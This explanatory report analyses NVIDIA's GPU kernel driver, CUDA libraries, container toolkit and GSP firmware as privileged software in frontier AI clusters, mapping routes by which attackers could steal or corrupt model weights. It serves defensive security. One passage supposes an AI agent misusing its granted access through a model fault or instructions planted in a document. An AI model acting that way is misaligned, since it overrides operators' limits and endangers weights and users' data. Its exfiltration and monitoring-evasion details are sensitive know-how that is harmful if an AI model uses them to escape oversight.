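# NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA and container toolkit as privileged software in frontier AI clusters

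## The software between a model and an NVIDIA GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many arithmetic operations at once. Training or running a large AI model is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well, so developers of the most capable ("frontier") models use clusters of many thousands of them. NVIDIA makes a large share of those GPUs. Each GPU sits in a server, called the host, whose ordinary processor (the CPU) runs the operating system and sends work to the GPU.

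Three pieces of NVIDIA software connect the host and the GPU. The kernel driver runs as part of the host's operating system and controls the GPU. The CUDA libraries run inside every program that uses the GPU and turn the program's calls into GPU commands. Many clusters also run jobs in containers, which are packaged programs that share one host but see separate files. NVIDIA's container toolkit usually gives each container access to the GPU.

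All this software runs on machines that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An operator therefore needs to know what each piece of software could read or change if someone had tampered with it. Working that out requires a few ideas from operating systems.

### Kernel, root and memory

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Its code runs in a CPU mode that allows every instruction and gives access to all of memory. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode and must call the kernel to open a file, send network traffic or use a device. The kernel isolates running programs, called processes, from one another by maintaining page tables for each one, which translate the addresses the process uses into physical locations in memory. A process cannot address a location missing from its tables.

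Root is the administrator account on Linux. A process running as root has page tables like any other process, but the kernel grants nearly all its requests, including requests to load new code into the kernel. Code already in the kernel can act without making such requests.

A GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, bypassing the CPU and its page tables. This is called direct memory access (DMA). GPUs have their own page tables, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes their layout and an attack on them. Each process that uses the GPU gets a separate set, stored in GPU memory. Each entry holds a physical address and a two-bit field that marks the address as GPU memory or host memory. Anyone who can write these entries can point one at another process's data or at host memory.

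The IOMMU provides a second check on the host's side. It translates addresses for devices much as the CPU's memory management unit does for programs, according to Lenovo Press' *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel*. The kernel chooses which pages of host memory to map for a device, and the IOMMU blocks the device's access to the rest.

According to *Glider* (2014), a paper on driver design, a GPU driver starts the hardware, manages its resources for applications, and isolates those applications from each other. To start the hardware, the driver has to load firmware and write control registers. To move data by DMA, it has to find the physical pages behind a program's addresses, pin them in memory, and give the device the list. To isolate programs on the GPU, as the kernel does on the CPU, it has to prevent them from writing the GPU's page tables. An ordinary process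 can't do any of this, so the driver runs in the kernel and an administrator needs root to install it.

### Setting up the GPU

A Python program might use the line `y = x @ W` to multiply a layer's input, `x`, by one of the model's weight matrices, `W`. The program uses PyTorch, an open-source framework that researchers at Meta created. The program and PyTorch run in one ordinary process, with the rights of the user who started it. That process has loaded the weights from storage, so `W` is unencrypted in its memory. Malicious code in PyTorch, or in any other package that the program imports, could copy or alter `W`.

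PyTorch calls CUDA libraries to do its arithmetic, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. A "user-mode driver" beneath them translates CUDA calls into commands for the hardware. NVIDIA writes the libraries and the driver, and keeps most of their code closed. When it began to publish the source code of its kernel modules in 2022, it stated that user-mode parts such as CUDA would stay closed source. The libraries load into the same process as PyTorch, so they can access the same memory and have the same rights.

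Before the GPU can compute anything, the user-mode driver has to call the kernel driver, which it does through device files. NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities* lists these files. `/dev/nvidia0` represents the first GPU in the host and `/dev/nvidia1` the second, while files such as `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` serve the whole system. Device files store no data, but a process that opens one can send requests to the kernel driver, which runs code in response. File permissions determine which processes can open the files, as do cgroups, a kernel feature that restricts the resources a group of processes can use.

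According to an old edition of NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, those permissions let every user on the host read and write the device files by default, so any local program can reach the driver's request-handling code. A small helper, nvidia-modprobe, loads the kernel driver and creates missing device files. NVIDIA's installer marks it "setuid root", so it runs with root's rights whichever user starts it. Ubuntu's copy of the manual page recommends using the Linux distribution's own mechanisms instead where possible.

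NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists five modules in the kernel driver. The central one is `nvidia.ko`, and `nvidia-uvm.ko` manages memory that the CPU and GPU share. `nvidia-peermem.ko` matters in clusters because it gives InfiniBand network adapters direct read and write access to GPU memory, according to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*. The other two mainly serve displays. NVIDIA has published the source of its open kernel modules since May 2022. According to NVIDIA, GPUs of the Blackwell generation or later work only with these open modules.

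For the example program, the kernel driver reserves GPU memory, writes the process's GPU page tables and creates a channel, the queue through which the process submits work. The *VUDA* paper on sharing one GPU between graphics and computation (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that each channel also selects the page tables that apply to its work, so two programs can take turns on the GPU in separate address spaces. Finally, the driver maps one of the GPU's registers, the "doorbell", into the process's address space. The program can now copy `x` and `W` into GPU memory.

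Since the Turing generation, a small processor on the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP), has by default handled initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. The GSP's firmware is closed, and NVIDIA ships it as files with the driver. The kernel driver and the firmware exchange messages through queues in host memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted these messages on an H100 GPU and decoded 1,588 command types.

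The host cannot load arbitrary firmware onto the GSP. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a separate security processor starts first, from read-only memory inside the chip. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver sends this processor the location and signature of a first piece of firmware. The processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then authenticates and loads the main GSP firmware. These checks stop an outsider from substituting other code, but they do not protect against flawed or malicious code that NVIDIA itself has signed.

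### The multiplication and its result

Once the set-up is complete, the multiplication takes a shorter path that bypasses the kernel. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed it from NVIDIA's published driver source and from the commands themselves:

1. PyTorch gives cuBLAS the addresses of `x`, `W` and `y`, and cuBLAS picks a GPU program for the job. (CUDA's own word for such a program is "kernel", which has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.)
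2. The user-mode driver writes the commands into a buffer and adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to the channel's queue.
3. It moves the queue's index forward and writes the channel's number to the doorbell.
4. The GPU fetches the entry and then the commands, and distributes the work to its computing units. They read `x` and `W` through the GPU page tables and write `y` to GPU memory.
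5. A last command writes an agreed value to an agreed address. Because the GPU executes a channel's commands in order, the process knows on finding the value there that `y` is ready.
6. If the Python program needs `y` on the CPU, a copy command moves it into host memory by DMA.

NVIDIA built the path this way for speed, since switching into the operating system kernel at every launch would take time. This makes a cluster harder to monitor, because a tool that records calls to the kernel will show a program opening the device files and reserving memory, but not the individual computations.

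Yan and colleagues got around this by modifying the kernel driver. Every process has to obtain its doorbell mapping from the driver, so they had the driver set a hardware watchpoint on that address. Each write to the doorbell then paused the process, and the driver read the complete set of commands before letting the write through. They did this to measure performance, but a malicious kernel driver could use the same access to read and change the commands of every program on the GPU.

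### Kernel privilege and access to weights

Software between a model and the GPU can have two distinct kinds of power: control of the host's kernel and access to unencrypted weights. A CUDA library has access to the unencrypted weights but no control of the kernel.

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the network, but as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU processes them. cuBLAS receives the address of `W` because it has to read the matrix to multiply it. A malicious version could therefore read every matrix that passed through it, without exploiting a flaw or needing unusual permissions. To get the weights off the machine, it would still need a network connection, a shared disk or another route that the process's own permissions allow it to use.

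Ordinary code inside the process can also interfere with the driver's work. The VUDA system, by Xu and colleagues, relies on this. It preloads a small library into the application, and the library intercepts the closed CUDA software's requests for channels and alters them before they reach the kernel driver. Xu and colleagues did not have to modify the driver.

A compromised library can also do damage without stealing anything. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in the cuBLAS code in GPU memory, then ran five image-recognition models that used it. The models' accuracy fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent in every case, while running time changed by less than 7 percent. They made the change by attacking the memory chips, not by supplying a doctored library, but the experiment shows how much accuracy can depend on one instruction in cuBLAS. The weights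 stayed intact, so an integrity check on them would have found nothing.

Kernel privilege is broader, because code in the kernel can read the memory of every process on the host. Without confidential computing, according to Gu and colleagues, a host's administrators can also freely read and modify the GPU's memory and control registers over the PCIe connection. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore reach the model weights, other users' jobs, and any passwords or keys on the host that give access to other machines, and can tamper with the security software that should detect the intrusion. Confidential computing encrypts a workload's memory and shuts out the host's administrators, but the NVIDIA kernel driver then runs inside the protected virtual machine and keeps its kernel privilege there.

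The two powers call for separate defenses. A flawless kernel driver does not stop a malicious CUDA library from copying weights, but strictly limiting the process's outbound connections might. That limit offers little protection against a malicious kernel driver if the host's own kernel enforces it.

### From the GPU back to the host

GSP firmware is harder to classify because it has no privilege on the CPU but helps run a device that can write to host memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which is based on Ampere and earlier designs, explains that the GPU's management processors can transfer data to and from both GPU memory and system memory. Code at their highest privilege level has access to "pretty much everything on the chip", but the main GSP firmware on Ampere runs one level lower.

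A hostile GPU's reach into the host depends first on the IOMMU. NVIDIA's *Programming Systems with Multiple GPUs*, part of its CUDA guide, requires operators to disable the IOMMU on bare-metal Linux (Linux running without virtualization), because direct transfers between GPUs over PCIe could otherwise silently corrupt memory. The same guide recommends enabling it for virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's documentation, direct transfers between GPUs and network adapters need an IOMMU that is either off or in pass-through mode. In pass-through mode, a device uses physical addresses, so the IOMMU no longer restricts which memory it can reach. A bare-metal cluster that follows this advice therefore has no IOMMU barrier between its GPUs and the rest of host memory.

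Even when fully on, the IOMMU did not completely protect the kernel from the GPU, because the kernel driver has to share some buffers with the GPU to communicate with it. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. In one, a false length made the driver write past the end of a kernel buffer, and an unprivileged program used that write to become root.

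The first half of that attack has narrow conditions. It used Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory cells so often that bits change in a neighboring row, and it worked on an RTX A6000 workstation card with error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues knew of no such attack on the HBM memory in server-class GPUs. The second half applies more widely, since they confirmed that the driver's checks were missing in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, regardless of GPU model. Anyone who controlled the GPU by other means, including malicious GSP firmware, could have exploited the missing checks. They propose that the driver copy data from the GPU into a separate buffer and check its bounds before using it.

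### What a container shares with its host

A container is a group of processes with a private set of files and a restricted list of devices. Unlike a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, a container uses the host's kernel, so all the containers on a machine share one NVIDIA kernel driver. A program in one container that exploits a flaw in that driver can gain control of the others.

A newly created container cannot use a GPU because its cgroup does not permit access to the device files, and its private directory tree does not contain them. Both are simple to fix, but the container also needs a CUDA user-mode driver that matches the host's kernel driver. NVIDIA warns that all components of the driver stack must come from the same release. A container image built months ago on another machine cannot be relied on to match, so the user-mode driver libraries have to come from the host.

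When a container starts, NVIDIA's container toolkit, whose source is public, makes the device files and the host's driver libraries appear inside it. It does this partly through a hook, a program that the container runtime runs on the host with high privilege. The toolkit is dangerous because it acts with root privileges on the host while handling a container whose contents an attacker may have prepared, even though it takes no part in the multiplication and never needs to touch `W`.

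### Layers, privileges and reach

The table assumes malicious code in one layer at a time, on a host without confidential computing.

| Layer | Author and source | Privilege | Reach over weights | Reach over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python program and PyTorch | Model developer and open-source contributors; PyTorch's source is public | Ordinary process | Can read and alter all weights that the process loads | Whatever the process's user may open, write or send |
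| CUDA libraries, including the user-mode driver | NVIDIA; mostly closed | Same process, same rights | Same as PyTorch, and can falsify results while the weights stay intact | Same as PyTorch |
| Container toolkit | NVIDIA; public | Root on the host while a container starts | All weights on the host, by way of root | All files and processes; can load code into the kernel |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA; public for the open kernel modules | Kernel | Weights of every process, in host memory and GPU memory | Complete |
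| GSP firmware | NVIDIA; closed and signed | Privileged inside the GPU, none on the CPU | Weights in that GPU's memory | All host memory if the IOMMU is off or in pass-through mode; otherwise the driver's shared buffers, from which Lin and colleagues reached root |

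## Which frontier clusters depend on this software, and what a compromise would reach

NVIDIA wrote in early 2026 that developers had trained most of the leading large language models on its platforms. Google's frontier clusters and roughly half of Anthropic's computing power do not run NVIDIA's driver and libraries, so it would be wrong to say that nearly every frontier cluster does.

### Chips by developer

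The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated how much computing power five large US developers had at the end of 2025. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the results in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI worked mostly from power capacity, spending and chip sales, and its ranges are wide. The figures combine research, training and inference (running a finished model for users), as its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, so they do not show which chips do which job.

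| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Predominantly NVIDIA |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mainly Google's own TPUs; Google's whole fleet was about 75% TPU and 25% NVIDIA |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon's Trainium2 for about 52% of power; the rest TPU and NVIDIA |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's whole fleet was about 80% NVIDIA and 20% AMD, leaving out a small number of in-house chips |
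| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | NVIDIA |

OpenAI depends on NVIDIA for both training and inference. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on GB200 NVL72 systems and serves it entirely from them. It trained the later GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems in Oracle's cloud at Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom, and as of August it planned to start using the chip later that year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims its New Chips Can Outperform Nvidia Processors in Tests* (2026). Jalapeño could replace NVIDIA hardware for some serving, but not for training. OpenAI has also ordered 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave, and the capacity should start to arrive in the first half of 2027, according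 to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

Anthropic uses a more mixed set of chips. Trainium2 accounts for 52 percent of its power but only about 46 percent of its computing, because it does less arithmetic per watt than Anthropic's other chips. Much of that computing is at an Amazon campus in Indiana built around Anthropic's needs, where Epoch AI estimates there are about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver would not affect those chips, which have their own driver and firmware. But Anthropic's use of NVIDIA GPUs grew in 2026. In May it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 of them. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes software that distributes work across Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA and AMD chips. Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor Forlini's account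 of the prospectus separates Anthropic's training chips from its inference chips.

Google is the clearest exception. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Google also owns NVIDIA GPUs and agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, but some of these may be for its cloud customers rather than DeepMind. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

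Meta and SpaceXAI depend heavily on NVIDIA's GPU software. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and later built a cluster of 100,000 for frontier models. SpaceXAI's two Colossus campuses use NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. NVIDIA chips at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI make up about 52 percent of that total, assuming Meta's AI lab has the same mix of chips as Meta as a whole. Adding a quarter of DeepMind's computing power and everything at Anthropic except Trainium raises the share to about 69 percent. By these rough estimates, most but far from all US frontier computing relied on NVIDIA's software at the end of 2025.

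Epoch AI has not published comparable estimates for Chinese developers, and its estimate of NVIDIA chips in China does not account for smuggled ones. The best evidence on what these developers use is an audit by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026. Many of the top Chinese and US developers had trained at least one model on NVIDIA chips. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab for which the audit recorded use of Huawei's Ascend chips. The audit relied on voluntary disclosures and covered only training, so it does not show which chips run Chinese models after training. Disclosure is also poor among closed models. Hugging Face notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38 percent of them.

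### Why Wiz's figures do not measure frontier labs

In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz put the share of cloud environments affected by a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit at 35 percent. In 2025, it put the share for a different flaw at 37 percent. Both figures describe cloud environments, so they don't directly measure how many frontier clusters depend on this software.

Both figures are percentages of environments, not GPUs, so a company with one GPU server counts as much as a developer with 100,000, and a handful of frontier developers barely affects the total. A percentage of GPUs would still mostly reflect other users, since most AI computing power is used outside frontier labs, according to the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures also cover only the toolkit, and a cluster can run the kernel driver without it.

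The two figures indicate that the toolkit is common enough in ordinary clouds to give attackers good reason to study it, whether or not they are targeting a frontier lab. They don't establish a rising trend, because they describe different flaws in different ranges of versions. The 2025 flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*.

### What a shared dependency means

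Developers that use NVIDIA GPUs run much of the same code, so a flaw in the kernel driver can exist at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI at once, even if they use different releases. The missing checks that Lin and colleagues found, for instance, persisted through a long series of releases. An attacker would still have to get into each developer's cluster separately, since the flaw is useful only to someone who can already send requests to the driver or control the GPU. But the attacker has to do the difficult work of finding the flaw and learning to exploit it only once.

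Developers that run the same version also risk failing at the same time. If NVIDIA introduces a bug in a release, or an attacker slips malicious code into it, every developer that installs it is affected, while those still on the previous release are not. Exploits that corrupt memory also tend to depend on where a particular release places its code and data, so an attacker may have to adapt them for a developer on another version. Staggered updates reduce the damage from a bad release but leave some machines exposed to old flaws for longer.

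Someone who obtained the signing key for GSP firmware could sign a malicious version that would pass the GPU's signature check at every developer with matching GPUs, whichever driver release each developer used. They would still need to deliver the file, either through NVIDIA's own releases or by gaining root on the host. Reviewing the source of the open kernel modules would not reveal the malicious code, because the firmware is closed source.

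Developers that rent from the same cloud provider share a dependency that has little to do with NVIDIA. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic already used Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus and also rents capacity there to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI. An intruder who took over a provider's administrative systems might reach several developers, even if they used different driver versions. At Amazon or Google, the same intrusion could extend to Trainium or TPU clusters.

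Developers that share a provider may still use separate machines. Wiz was most concerned about services that run several customers' containers on one host, where a malicious customer could escape from a container and read the others' models. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, and TensorWave will reserve its new capacity for OpenAI, as Dina reported. At sites like these, a container escape would not directly expose another developer's weights, but it could let an attacker get from an unimportant job to an important one if the developer runs both on the same host.

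### The most capable attacker

How much of this an operator has to defend against depends on who is attacking. The usual scale comes from the research organization RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report divides attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" and defines a security level (SL) for each, meaning a system that could probably stop that class of attacker. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and estimates how feasible each is for each class.

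*Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights from the research organization FAR.AI, describes security level 1 (SL1) as enough against amateurs. SL3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026, updated in June) develops the highest security level into 43 controls, which extend NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls. The goal is to reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan for those years ahead. The taskforce behind the standard also aims to cover supply chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

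The standard's *Threat Model* defines the top-tier attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access to systems that the state has built up over decades.

Such an attacker can pay people to look for unknown flaws in the driver, or try to place someone inside NVIDIA or a cloud provider. Shared code makes that spending more attractive, since one exploit may work against several developers. Prompt patching is still necessary because it removes flaws that weaker attackers also know about, but a fully patched driver is not evidence that a cluster could resist such an operation.

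### Where an attacker starts

Even this attacker needs a way to get code onto a machine or to have someone install it.

A container starts from a package of files called an image. Wiz describes several ways an attacker could get a malicious image to run: tricking a developer, tampering with a repository where the organization stores its images, or using a service that lets customers supply their own. The host does not have to be reachable from the internet. Once someone on the inside starts the image, a flaw in the container toolkit can give the attacker root access.

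An attacker with a stolen password or key can log in as an ordinary user. Under the default device-file permissions, that is enough access to try to exploit a flaw in the kernel driver.

If a job imports a Python package that contains malicious code, that code can copy the job's weights without exploiting any flaw in NVIDIA's software. A driver flaw would also let the code reach the rest of the host.

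An AI agent that writes and runs programs starts with whatever access its operator gave it. It might misuse that access because of a fault in the model or because someone planted instructions in a document it read. Such agents may become more common, since the *Threat Model* treats a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Agents doing that research would need GPUs, and therefore access to the driver.

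An attacker inside NVIDIA's build or release process could put malicious code in the driver or the CUDA libraries. Customers would install the compromised version themselves, and it would run with all the privileges of the version it replaced.

What the attacker gains next depends on the machine. A host in a training cluster often holds only part of a large model because the whole model does not fit. But a training job regularly saves complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to shared storage, and an attacker who controls the job can read any checkpoint the job can read. The attacker can also change the model during training. Hosts exchange updates throughout training, so a change made on one can spread to all the others.

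An inference node holds finished weights, or part of them if the model is split across hosts, along with users' prompts and the model's answers. It must send output to users, which gives an intruder a possible route for sending out stolen data.

A researcher's machine may not hold a frontier model, although the speaker in *Security* said that labs still sometimes keep weights on researchers' hardware and laptops. Its main value to an attacker may be the credentials it stores for the cluster. It can also hold research code and notes on training methods. RAND, in a later report, considers this kind of information much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's knowledge.

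| Starting point | Training node | Inference node | Researcher's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image | Data and keys available to the container; with an escape, every job on the host | The model, if this image serves it; with an escape, every model on the host | Folders shared with the container; with an escape, all files and saved credentials |
| Login | The account's own files; with a driver flaw, root | The account's own files; with a driver flaw, weights and prompts | The user's code, notes and cluster credentials |
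| Compromised job | Its part of the weights, readable checkpoints and the ability to alter training | Weights and prompts that the job handles | Any model it loads and whatever the researcher's account can open |
| Agent running code | Its permitted files and jobs; with a driver or toolkit flaw, root | Nothing, if the operator keeps agents off these hosts; otherwise the same as a login | Everything the researcher can open, if it runs under their account |
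| Control of the vendor | Weights and training on every host that installs the release | Weights and prompts on every host that installs the release | Control of the machine, if it uses NVIDIA's driver |

The table assumes that no other defense stops the attacker. For example, a malicious driver in a cluster with no outbound connections could still corrupt a training run, but the attacker would need another way to get the weights out.

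## What the open kernel modules let an outsider inspect

NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel driver since 2022, but the GSP firmware and most of the CUDA libraries remain closed, so an operator can inspect only some of the software that handles model weights.

### From closed to open modules

NVIDIA released its first open kernel modules on May 11, 2022, with the beta driver 515.43.04, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA releases open source Linux GPU kernel modules, Beta Driver 515.43.04 out* (2022). It licensed the code under both MIT and the GPL, so anyone may change and redistribute it. At first NVIDIA considered the modules ready for production only on data center GPUs of the Turing and Ampere generations. Support for gaming and workstation cards was "alpha-quality".

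As late as driver branch R550, NVIDIA's installer chose the closed ("proprietary") modules by default. On July 17, 2024, Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, announced that the open modules would become the default from R560. By then, according to the announcement, applications ran at least as fast on them as on the closed ones. The choice now depends on the GPU:

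| GPU generation | Open modules | Proprietary modules |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Do not work | Required |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Work, and NVIDIA recommends them | Work |
| Grace Hopper systems; Blackwell and later | Required | Do not work |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems, which are Blackwell machines and so need the open modules. A cluster of ordinary H100 servers can use either the open or the proprietary modules.

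NVIDIA lists five features that work only with the open modules, even on an H100. Of these, confidential computing matters most for security. GPUDirect Storage copies data between storage and GPU memory without passing it through host memory, and heterogeneous memory management lets GPU programs use ordinary host memory addresses. The other two are support for dma-buf, a standard Linux way to share memory between devices, and control over which CPU cores handle the GPU's memory faults.

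### What moved into the firmware

The open modules work only on GPUs with a GSP. NVIDIA had gradually moved driver work to the GSP in the year before the 2022 release. The core of the driver, which NVIDIA calls the Resource Manager, is now split between the CPU and the GSP, according to NVIDIA's notes in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The GSP part controls clock speeds and temperature, among other things, while the CPU part still answers requests from programs and arranges their access to memory.

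The technical blog threedots.ovh followed this change from the outside. In 2021, the firmware was a 34 MB file, according to threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021). The next year threedots.ovh compared the two kinds of kernel module around the time of the first open release:

| Component | Proprietary driver | Open driver |
|---|---|---|
| Main kernel binary | 44 MB | 6.3 MB |
| Display binary | 1.5 MB | 1.8 MB |
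| GSP firmware | 39 MB, optional | 39 MB, required |

The first row overstates how much code moved, because the proprietary binary also contains firmware for other processors on the GPU and supports generations that have no GSP. Most of the firmware file is data. Its main program has about 9.7 MB of executable code, according to the section sizes listed by threedots.ovh. That is still more than the entire main binary of the open driver, although the sizes are only roughly comparable because the two run on different kinds of processor.

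This division let NVIDIA keep proprietary code out of the host's kernel without publishing everything the driver does, as threedots.ovh pointed out. An operator who reads the open modules sees only the smaller part of the driver, and the rest runs on the GPU.

The driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues, one for the driver's commands and one for the GSP's results. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, each message has a header for the queue, a second header with the number of the requested function, and the parameters. A message can fill up to 16 pages of memory, and the driver splits longer ones.

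On an H100, Gu and colleagues found 63 slots in each queue and a table with the physical address of every slot. With confidential computing on, the driver and the GSP encrypt the parameters but leave the headers readable to the host. Someone who builds the open modules can add code that logs each command before encryption and each reply after decryption. The log doesn't show what the GSP did between receiving a command and replying.

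### Where the view ends

Gu and colleagues used this kind of logging to examine six routes by which data crosses between a protected virtual machine and its GPU. They could follow the data step by step on five of them, because the host-side code for those routes is in the open modules. On one route they timed 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a hostile host could learn something about a transfer's size from its timing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

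The sixth route, used by CUDA, carries the model weights and the user's data. The researchers saw the CUDA user-mode driver fetch encryption keys from the kernel driver, but they could not see how it used them, because that code is closed. They put question marks in their results for whether the route keeps data secret and intact, and called their account of how it probably works "reasoned speculation". An auditor who trusts the kernel modules completely would still have to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that this route protects the weights.

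Code inside the GPU is just as hard to check. According to an NVIDIA talk, one of the chip's security processors, the FSP, turns on confidential computing and performs attestation, but in NVIDIA's patents another processor, the SEC2, does both. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which was true for the H100. They also read the 16 MB address range through which the host accesses the GPU's control registers. Turning on confidential computing hid nearly everything, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what each register does.

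When a program running under confidential computing frees GPU memory, the open modules write commands to overwrite it, sign them and send them to the SEC2. An auditor can check all of these steps in the source, but whether the SEC2 carries out the commands correctly depends on closed code. The auditor could allocate GPU memory after a wipe and search it for old data, though a clean result would cover only the cases tried.

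A determined auditor can also reverse-engineer the firmware. The GSP's main file is in a standard format for RISC-V processors, so ordinary tools recognize it, but NVIDIA removed the function names. The auditor may have to repeat some of the work for each release because, according to Phoronix, the firmware has no stable interface.

### What a lab can do with the source

Outsiders can read the source code, which can reveal flaws such as the missing length checks that Lin and colleagues exploited, but cannot show that no flaws remain, especially in code this large. According to NVIDIA's README, reproduced in SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, the code is shared with the proprietary driver and NVIDIA processes it before publication, so the published files are not exactly what its engineers work on.

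Reading the source also does not show what is running on the hosts. NVIDIA's installer compiles a thin layer that fits the driver to the host's kernel, but it supplies the rest of the module as a precompiled binary. A lab could review the source, run the installer, and still have no proof that the installed module matches the source it reviewed.

A reviewer who has studied one release can concentrate on the lines that changed in the next. Comparing the two shows every change in the kernel code, but NVIDIA publishes only one snapshot per release from an internal codebase, so the public history doesn't divide the changes into small steps with a reason for each. A security fix may sit among thousands of unrelated edits. For the GSP firmware, the comparison shows only that one large binary has replaced another, although a new or altered command in the kernel code can hint at what changed.

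**Build it.** NVIDIA documents the procedure:

1. Remove the existing driver.
2. Run the installer with the option that leaves out the kernel modules, so that it installs the libraries and firmware.
3. Download the source of the same release.
4. Compile the modules with the tools that built the host's kernel, and install them.

Some Linux distributions build the open modules for their users. AlmaLinux, for example, keeps its own build instructions and has updated them to release 590.48.01.

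A lab that builds the modules itself knows that they came from the source it reviewed, provided nobody has tampered with the compiler or the build machine. NVIDIA still supplies the firmware and the CUDA libraries as binaries, which must come from the same release as the modules.

Linux can refuse to load any kernel module that lacks a signature from an approved key. If a lab signs its own build of the driver and approves only its own key, an intruder with root would need that key or a flaw in the kernel to load an altered driver. The signature proves that the lab approved this exact file, but not that the code in it is safe.

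Operators can also check which kind of module a host has by running `modinfo nvidia`, which lists the license as "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open modules and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary ones. This is useful for an inventory, but a malicious module could carry the same label.

The easiest parts of the driver to remove are the two modules that serve displays. A training server has no monitor, so it can usually run without them, and leaving them out requires no programming. A lab could also delete the code that handles requests its jobs never make, so that an attacker who can open the device files couldn't reach it. But the lab would have to repeat this work for every release and test that nothing else depended on the deleted code. The corresponding functions in the GSP firmware would remain.

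Someone with the source can also compile the driver with stronger defenses. The developer solbjorn did this for release 530.41.03 in *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module Source* by moving the whole driver into the Linux kernel's build system. The driver could then use the kernel's protections, including one that restricts where an indirect jump may land and another that shuffles the layout of data structures. These protections make flaws harder to exploit but don't remove them. Solbjorn described the result as "not perfect", and a frontier lab would need to test such a version thoroughly before using it.

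Outsiders can fuzz the modules, which means sending them large numbers of malformed inputs until one makes them misbehave. With the source, testers can compile in checks that catch memory errors as they happen, and can record which lines of code each input reached. Requests from ordinary programs and messages from the GPU both deserve attention. The GPU messages are harder to test because the driver relies on a working GSP, so testers have to alter its replies or imitate it.

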